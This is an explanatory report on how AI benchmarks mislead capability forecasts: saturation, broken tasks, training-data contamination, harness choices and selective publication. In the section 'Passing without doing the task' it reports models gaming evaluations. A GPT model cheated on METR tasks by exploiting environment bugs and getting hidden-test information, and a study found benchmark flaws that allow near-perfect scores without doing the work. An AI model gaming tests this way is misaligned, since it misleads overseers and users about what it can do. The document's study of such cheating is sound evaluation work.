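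A forecaster who assumes too high a ceiling on benchmark scores will predict future scores that can't be reached and underestimate what the models can already do.

Faulty tasks cause even more trouble for forecasts about reliability, such as forecasts of a model's 99% time horizon (the length of task it completes 99% of the time). METR notes that if faulty tasks capped scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. To measure that horizon properly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

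### Why new benchmarks start low

When a benchmark stops separating the leading models, researchers usually make a harder one. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the benchmark behind a two-year forecast may well saturate before the forecast period ends.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain the cycle with a simple model. A task reveals most about the leading systems when its difficulty is close to their ability, because they all pass much easier tasks and fail much harder ones. As systems improve, only the hardest tasks still separate them, and new tasks have to be harder still. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing such tasks will rise at an increasing rate because few experts can write them. But they assume this accelerating cost in their model, and their evidence that such experts are scarce comes from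 micro1, a labour platform with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The makers of a new benchmark want tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim for every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduce a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law, and call it truly frontier-level because even the best model scores only 12%.

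A low first score on a new benchmark may reflect how the designers chose the tasks more than what agents can do. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate tasks, and the best model has a 40% chance of succeeding at each one. The designer runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails. The model's score on the new benchmark is zero, but it would score about 40% if run again. Careful designers reduce this effect by running several models several times. Even so, models will fail some of the chosen tasks because of weaknesses specific to the current generation, and the next generation may overcome these without being much better in general.

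Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, started low and rose fast. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed in full. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and more in a second one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

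A straight line fitted to the March scores would have been useless for predicting the September scores. An S-curve would not have helped much either, because it is almost flat near zero, where models of very different ability get almost the same score.

Part of the rise could come from the scoring rule. For each level of a game that the agent completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

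An agent that completed every level with five times as many actions as the human baseline would score 4%. If it later completed the same levels with 25% more actions than the baseline, it would score 64%. But according to ARC Prize's account of how recent models play, a leading model generally needs about as many actions as people do once it understands how a game works. The rise in scores therefore probably came mostly from models understanding more of the games, rather than from using fewer actions on games they already understood.

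The set-up may have contributed too. In March, models received a short prompt, and their whole reply carried over to the next turn. In September, ARC Prize described a standard harness in which the model chooses which notes to keep. In earlier experiments on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way.

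### Breaks in the series

Replacing a benchmark also breaks the series of scores that a forecaster wants to extend. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 only a year later. The first two versions consist of static puzzles, while the third consists of games. The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best model in March 2026 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, although agents had not become worse in between. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which would again measure different abilities.

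OSWorld, a benchmark of computer desktop tasks for agents, also has a successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the new version and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. Forecasters can't simply add these scores to a trend from the original OSWorld. They need results from models tested on both versions to connect the two.

The OSWorld 2.0 results also show a gain in speed, which the score doesn't measure. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that does the same work in half the time may be much more useful even if its score hardly changes. When scores are near a ceiling, much of the remaining progress could come from gains like this.

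Some benchmark makers try to avoid the cycle by regularly adding new questions. This can limit leaks into training data, but the leading models may still score about the same. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 despite its regular updates, and LiveCodeBench, which is also updated regularly, had an index of 0.77.

### The shortage of long tasks

The time horizon has no upper limit, but METR's task set limits how long a horizon it can measure, because METR needs some tasks that the model passes and enough longer ones that it fails. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 tasks in the new set took 16 hours or more, so one more success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

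This shortage explains METR's 16-hour limit, the growing sensitivity of its estimates to analytical choices, and the wide interval around its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed that this measurement was extremely noisy. Saturation here makes a forecast more uncertain without obviously biasing it.

Long tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. If METR added 30 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people attempt each one, it would have to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that The Information reported, the best agent's time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 64 in a little over seven months, so the new tasks would soon be too short to measure the best agents.

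By September 2026, METR was using a different approach for some of its work. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days before the model's release. One task was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another tested how well the model judged conceptual arguments. Such tasks can show whether a model can do a particular kind of research work, but five results alone do not extend a trend based on 228 tasks.

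METR published an update on the time-horizon chart in November, but Kinniment and colleagues state in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### When saturation means success

If a saturated benchmark's tasks are sound and represent the ability well, the cluster of scores near the ceiling means that the leading models can do this kind of task. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation neutral in itself and a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery of the task.

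A saturated benchmark is enough for some forecasts. Someone who wants to know whether agents will soon be able to fix small, clearly described bugs may need only a sound benchmark on which several agents score close to 100%. The exact ranking of those agents matters little. The benchmark also remains useful for testing cheaper models, whose scores may still be well below the ceiling.

A saturated benchmark can't support an estimate of how fast ability is still growing, or of when agents will manage harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra's impressive results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize describes them as a step change. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim from these results that the model has general intelligence, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove this.

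### Joining benchmarks on one scale

If single benchmarks do not last, a forecaster can join many of them. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale:

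expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α, which is different from the exponent in the saturation index, describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. WeirdML has a gentler slope, so it separates models over a wider range of capability.

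As a simplified example of how the joining works, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and both it and a newer one have a slope of 0.1.

- Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 130.
- Model B scores 90% on the old benchmark, which puts it at 152. It scores 30% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 160.
- Model C has taken only the new benchmark and scores 70%, which puts it at about 169.

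Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared through B, which shares a benchmark with each. The old benchmark alone would have been of little use for measuring C, because C's expected score on it is about 98%. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with many models providing links like B's.

This method handles breaks in a series better than drawing a line from the last score on one benchmark to the first score on the next. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in a steady trend. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models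 arrived.

Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and provide a formula for converting capability into a time horizon. Extending the same line by 0.55 units a year to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a horizon of about 27 hours, or 18 to 42 hours across the interval for the growth rate. METR reportedly measured a horizon of one work week, again taken as 40 hours, which is longer than the central forecast but just inside the range. This comparison is as rough as the earlier one with METR's own trend.

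The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, the pattern for Anthropic's and Google's models was reversed. A forecast of coding ability based on the general index could therefore be too low for models from a company that concentrates on coding. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

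Benchmarks also keep their faults when they are joined. If 5% of the old benchmark's tasks in the example were impossible, Model B's score of 90% would put it at about 159 instead of 152. The difficulty of the new benchmark and the capability of Model C would rise by the same seven points, about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An undetected limit on one benchmark's scores can therefore shift every later result that depends on it, although other benchmarks would reduce the error in the real index.

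The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks. Almost all models score close to zero on them, where the S-curve is flat, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, anyone who uses the estimates to predict when models will reach 50% will predict too late a date.

The index also depends on a steady supply of new benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, are between 10% and 90%. It would therefore leave out a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark until researchers had made harder ones and tested the model on them.

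## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

A forecast of ability also depends on scores reflecting what agents can do, and scores can be wrong in three common ways. A grader may reject correct work because it checks for a requirement missing from the task description, which lowers the score. A model may have learned the answers in training, which raises the score. Researchers call the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in training data "contamination". An agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the task, which raises the score too.

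### Tests that reject correct work

Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen out faulty tasks. In February 2026, it reported an audit of the 138 tasks (of 500) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 still had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

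In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular detail of the solution. The tests for one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function called get_annotation. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

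The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model, o3, kept failing them. Broken tests are one reason a model would keep failing, so such faults should be much rarer among the other 362 tasks. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover those 362. Since o3 passed them consistently, they probably have few tests that reject correct patches, but they may have tests that accept wrong ones, which an audit of a model's failures is poorly suited to finding.

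OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from both public and private projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Coding agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, although nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

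A forecaster can't work out a benchmark's ceiling by subtracting the broken tasks from 100%, because agents can pass some broken tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, that subtraction suggests a ceiling of about 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. An 80.3% score means passing about 587 tasks, while only 482 were sound by the engineers' count, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers considered the main problem to be lenient tests that let incomplete work through. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering it.

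OpenAI also sells models that these benchmarks test, so it benefits if readers blame failures on the benchmark, and it might prefer to retire a benchmark on which its competitors do well. But it published examples that anyone can check against public code, and it reported contamination in its own models. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Stanford HAI describes a statistical search by the academic researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, who found that as many as one in twenty benchmark items were invalid. This is well below OpenAI's figures, but their search covered many kinds of AI test, and coding tasks taken from old projects may have more faults than most.

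### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct guess that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. If the model passed most of them from memory, contamination was hiding part of the drop in score caused by overly strict tests.

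OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a code comment word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had encountered some of the benchmark in training. It does not show how much their scores benefited, because OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorised, and a model might have solved some of those tasks without memorising them.

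In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect on scores. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in two steps. They first gave a model the beginnings of code snippets that recur within one project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess. If the model completed enough of them exactly, it had probably trained on that project. They then checked whether the project still contained the benchmark's fix when the model's training data ended. They counted a task as contaminated if both checks were positive. On three open models with known training data, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean tasks.

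When Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks, the success rates of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified fell by more than 20% on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours. This is a relative drop, so a rate of 50% would fall below 40%. The figure is uncertain because at most 45 of the 500 tasks take longer than an hour, and removing the contaminated ones leaves even fewer. The removed tasks may also have been easier, in which case scores would have dropped without any memorisation.

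Wu and colleagues also found that the drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which they attribute to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar problems. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues, without data, that the overlap between benchmark tasks and training data grows with each generation of models. Both could be right, because a model that has memorised a fix gains nothing from it if it could have solved the task anyway. Contamination could therefore become more common while its effect on scores gets smaller.

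Answers can also leak through the task itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the problem report or its comments for 32.67% of successful patches. An agent can pass such tasks by copying the solution, even if its model never trained on the project. The same paper cites Liang and colleagues, who found that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. The second figure suggests that much of what looks like memory is good guessing.

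### Passing without doing the task

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. METR considers an attempt cheating if it improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

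| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Depending on the scoring rule, estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as The Information reported later in 2026, that gap equals more than sixteen months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

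None of the three rules is a fully reliable measure of ability. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, excluding those attempts also makes it look more capable than it is. METR's usual rule, counting them as failures, seems the most sensible for someone who wants to know whether the model will do the work it is given, because a faked result is no use to them. It can still misjudge what the model would do under better instructions. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

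METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable judgement, but a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied on the trend to reach it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

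Cheating is possible on many other agent benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to search for flaws in ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. They found 219 distinct flaws, and on most of the ten they could get near-perfect scores without solving a single task. Published scores on these benchmarks are not necessarily fake, because the coding agents were looking for flaws on purpose, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation is supposed to be doing the tasks. But the study shows that on many benchmarks a high score is not enough to establish that an agent did the work, so somebody also has to check how it got the score.

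### High scores on two examples

An agent can also do well on the cases it has practised on and badly on others, without leaked answers or breaking into anything. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested this in October by asking coding agents to build other agents. In ten of their tasks, the coding agent started from scratch. It received two example cases and written requirements for the new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It could submit its work up to ten times and get feedback on those two cases. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the coding agent had never had access to.

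Five models attempted each of the ten tasks once, for 50 runs in total. In 11 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the two examples, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them was hard-coded to recognise phrases from its two examples and use queries written for them. It failed all six unseen cases.

The two figures cover the same systems, but the gap between them has several causes. The researchers chose the 11 for their high scores on the examples, and some of those scores were probably lucky. The unseen cases also test requirements that the examples leave out, so they are harder regardless of tuning. And many of the agents didn't work at all on new input. Of the 270 unseen runs that the researchers could trace, 58% ended without a valid result, nearly all because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time.

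Two other results from Wang and colleagues help separate these causes. In a second experiment, one model built agents for all ten tasks with more time allowed per case. The last scores on the examples averaged 70.3, compared with 31.5 on the unseen cases. This comparison includes every run, so picking the best ones can't explain the gap. In another set of tasks, coding agents had to improve an existing agent. The average improvement was 13.1 points on the practice cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Both sets of cases came from the same pool, so unseen requirements can't explain that gap, although luck in choosing the best of several versions could explain part of it.

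In the original 50 runs, a high score on the examples did not help predict the score on unseen cases. All 50 agents averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, slightly more than the average for the 11 agents that had looked excellent on the examples. The exact values are uncertain, partly because the model that graded the work had also built some of the agents. Results also varied widely when the researchers repeated some builds under identical conditions. On one task, three builds by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

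Published benchmarks have hundreds of tasks rather than two, which makes it much harder to tailor an agent to them, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks should usually be smaller than in AgentSWE. But a company that tests each new version of its agent on the same public benchmark does something similar to these coding agents, because it keeps whatever changes raise the score on tasks it already knows.

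### When a fault bends the trend

A forecaster who extends a trend can live with some of these faults. If a fault adds or removes the same number of points every year, it changes the level of the scores but not their growth:

change in score = change in ability + change in the fault's effect

Suppose the share of a benchmark's tasks that the best agent can really do rises by 15 percentage points a year.

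| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Straight-line forecast for year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent can really do | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Score if leaked answers always add 5 points | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Score if cheating adds 0, then 5, then 10 points | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Score if leaked answers add 10, then 5, then 0 points | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

If leaked answers add a constant 5 points, the forecast is 5 points too high, as every earlier score was. If cheating grows so that scores rise by 20 points a year, the forecast is 15 points too high. The forecaster might still predict the next score correctly if cheating keeps growing at the same rate, but the overestimate of ability gets larger every year. If the effect of leaked answers is shrinking, scores rise more slowly than ability and the forecast is too low.

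If tests reject correct work on a tenth of the tasks at every level of difficulty, they lower scores by a tenth, and measured growth falls from 15 points a year to 13.5. That error is small until scores get close to the ceiling. On a time-horizon chart, an error of the same proportion for every model, such as horizons that are all 20% too long, doesn't change the doubling time.

It's hard to say which of the real faults are growing. Cheating could well increase with ability, because a more capable agent is better at finding weaknesses in a test. The record rate METR detected for GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation, but one model isn't enough to show a trend. Cheating that METR misses counts as success and inflates its measurements. But METR usually counts detected cheating as failure, so if cheating becomes more common, its measurements may increasingly understate what models can do.

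Contamination could make progress look faster or slower than it was. The answers to a public benchmark spread across the internet as it ages, which should help newer models more than older ones. Yet the decline from 40% to 5% that Wu and colleagues found suggests that older scores on SWE-bench Verified were the most inflated. If so, coding ability grew faster between 2023 and 2025 than the scores did. In that case, a forecaster who lowered the growth rate to correct for contamination would have made the forecast worse.

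### Audits, fresh tasks and hidden tests

Audits can find faulty tasks, but they are slow and expensive. Engineers made 1,430 separate judgements to review the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI published the results only after scores had passed 80%. Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong with a task. For the kinds of fault that OpenAI's agent-assisted review identified, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. Better models are making audits cheaper because they can inspect tests and failed attempts in bulk. That makes it more important to have auditors other than the companies that sell the models.

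Benchmark makers can also repair the weaknesses they find. The Berkeley researchers reduced the share of tasks that an agent could pass by cheating from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and fixed every weakness they knew of in two of them. These four had no fatal design flaws, though, and a later model may find weaknesses that today's tools miss. Once the tests change, new scores also can't be compared directly with old ones, just as if the benchmark had been replaced.

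Testing agents on tasks created after their training data ends is the most direct protection against contamination, and *The Recall Trap* (2026) calls such a benchmark "the decisive control". But a lower score on new tasks does not by itself measure contamination, because the new tasks may be harder or test something else. For example, the best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents have to discover bugs by using the software. The gap between that and 80% on SWE-bench Verified would be almost no evidence of leaked answers, because finding a bug is a different skill from fixing one that somebody has described. Public tasks also stay fresh only until the next round of training, which can include them.

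Some developers filter old benchmarks instead. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks three versions of SWE-bench for problems that its models seem to have memorised and leaves them out of its headline scores. This removes the most obvious cases, but if companies remove different tasks, their scores no longer come from the same test. The check can also miss contamination that leaves no visible trace. *SWE Atlas* compares agents' passing solutions with the human-written ones and finds no sign of word-for-word copying, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination.

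Hidden tests prevent an agent from tailoring its work to the grader, as long as they stay hidden. Agents were never given SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the tests came from public projects, so models could learn about them in training. GPT-5.6 Sol also obtained information about hidden tests during some of METR's tasks. Keeping everything private reduces both risks, but then outsiders can't check the tasks for faults, as they could with the pylint example. A hidden test can also be as strict or lenient as a public one, and a project's maintainers might still reject a patch that honestly passes it.

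The most useful evidence for a forecast would come from testing several generations of models on familiar and fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Ideally, all the models would run in the same harness, and people would check how each attempt passed. If every generation scored ten points higher on the familiar tasks, the gap would hardly affect the trend. If the gap grew from ten points to twenty, part of the apparent progress on the familiar tasks would come from flaws such as leaked answers.

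## What gets published, and when

Even a benchmark with sound tasks, no leaked answers and no cheating can mislead a forecaster who sees only some of its results, or sees them late. Selective publication usually makes current systems look better than they are, and delay makes them look worse.

### The best of several runs

Selective reporting means publishing only some of the runs, systems, settings or benchmarks that a team tried, usually the favourable ones. In the simplest case, a team runs its agent several times and publishes only the best score.

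The same agent can score differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Most papers report a single run per task, so Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of two or three points may be noise.

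Picking the highest score turns this noise into a bias. Suppose that n systems are equally able and that each score has a standard error of s points. On average, the highest score will be too high by

excess = E(n) × s

where E(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten systems E(n) is 1.54, so with a standard error of 2 points the best of them will show about 3 points too much.

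| Number of equally able systems | E(n) | Excess with a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The ten scores could come from one team that ran its agent ten times, or from ten teams that each sent one score to a leaderboard. The top score is too high in both cases, even though the ten teams hid nothing. Real entries differ in ability, and if one is far ahead of the rest, its score is barely inflated.

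Repeated attempts also reduce the excess. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counts 101 agents on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but each agent attempts every task five times. Averaging five runs divides the run-to-run error by √5. If that were the only error, the excess for 100 equally able agents would fall from 5.0 points to about 2.2.

A forecaster should subtract the excess when predicting ability, but not when predicting the top score on a leaderboard, because the future top score will probably contain it too. The excess can also create a false trend. If a leaderboard grows from ten equally able entries to 100, its top score rises by about 1.9 points without any progress in ability.

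### The best harness

The choice of harness can matter far more than the choice of run. Besides the standard harness, where the model keeps only its own notes, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in one called the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. These are the scores and total costs at four of the six settings for reasoning effort:

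| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, measure different things. The 62.7% is for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal harness. The 99.9% measures how well GPT-6 Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. It is also the best of six settings, which averaged 98.3%, so choosing the best setting added a further 1.6 points.

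A score from the company's own harness isn't necessarily inflated. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained why the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had played so badly. The official harness of the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so the official harness's score may be the misleading one for a forecast about those products.

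Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead forecasters. After GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Both gains are large, but a forecaster who used the 92-point figure would credit the model with 37 points that came from the harness. The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games and the 99.9% from the semi-private ones.

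### Private tests before a release

A company can also test several models in private and release the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this on Chatbot Arena, whose ratings Pimpale and colleagues used as the input to their forecasts. They collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release and Google had tested ten, but they found no private variants from academic laboratories. A company could withdraw the variants it didn't want, and the public never learned their scores.

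How much this raises a rating is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants with an average rating of 1200 and keeps the best. They give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

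Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that keeps only its highest-rated variant benefits from that noise. The 95% intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. By the formula for the expected highest of several scores, a company that entered 27 equally good variants and kept the highest would gain about 21 points on average. That is twice LMArena's figure and well below the simulated ones. It would raise the win rate against an equally good model from 50% to about 53%, and the gain would shrink with more votes, as LMArena argues.

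Variants also differ in quality, and a gain from choosing a better one lasts. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097 in the same experiment. LMArena considers this selection a benefit of testing, because the public gets the better model. The argument holds only if the company releases the model it tested, and if winning votes on the site reflects the ability the forecaster cares about.

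For Llama 4, Meta entered a version of its Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) reproduces the site's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site would add the publicly downloadable version. Until then, the rating readers saw was for a different model from the one they could download.

Private tests also give companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the gain on the live site could differ.

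Both sides have something at stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. Willison, who belongs to neither side, was disappointed that the site's first reply didn't address cherry-picking. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows several private variants, but Arena now marks a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. These new votes remove the luck from the winner's rating, but readers still don't learn how many variants lost.

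In a forecast that uses these ratings, such an advantage would distort the trend only if it changed over time, for instance if companies tested more variants every year.

### Favourable benchmarks and missing costs

Companies also decide which benchmarks to put in an announcement. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor, and the company tests both on 20 benchmarks, with a standard error of 2 points for each score. The new model will score higher on some benchmarks by luck. If the company shows only the five largest gains, the new model will appear to have improved by about 3.4 points on average.

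Real improvements differ between benchmarks too. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists four gains that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 over GPT-5.5, ranging from 5.8 points on Agents' Last Exam to 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0. A forecaster who knew only the OSWorld 2.0 gain would estimate a rate of progress 2.6 times as high as one who knew only the Agents' Last Exam gain. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks, but the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. All of these numbers may be accurate, and a company may have good reasons to lead with its strengths. A forecaster can reduce the problem by choosing benchmarks before a model comes out and checking the same ones every time.

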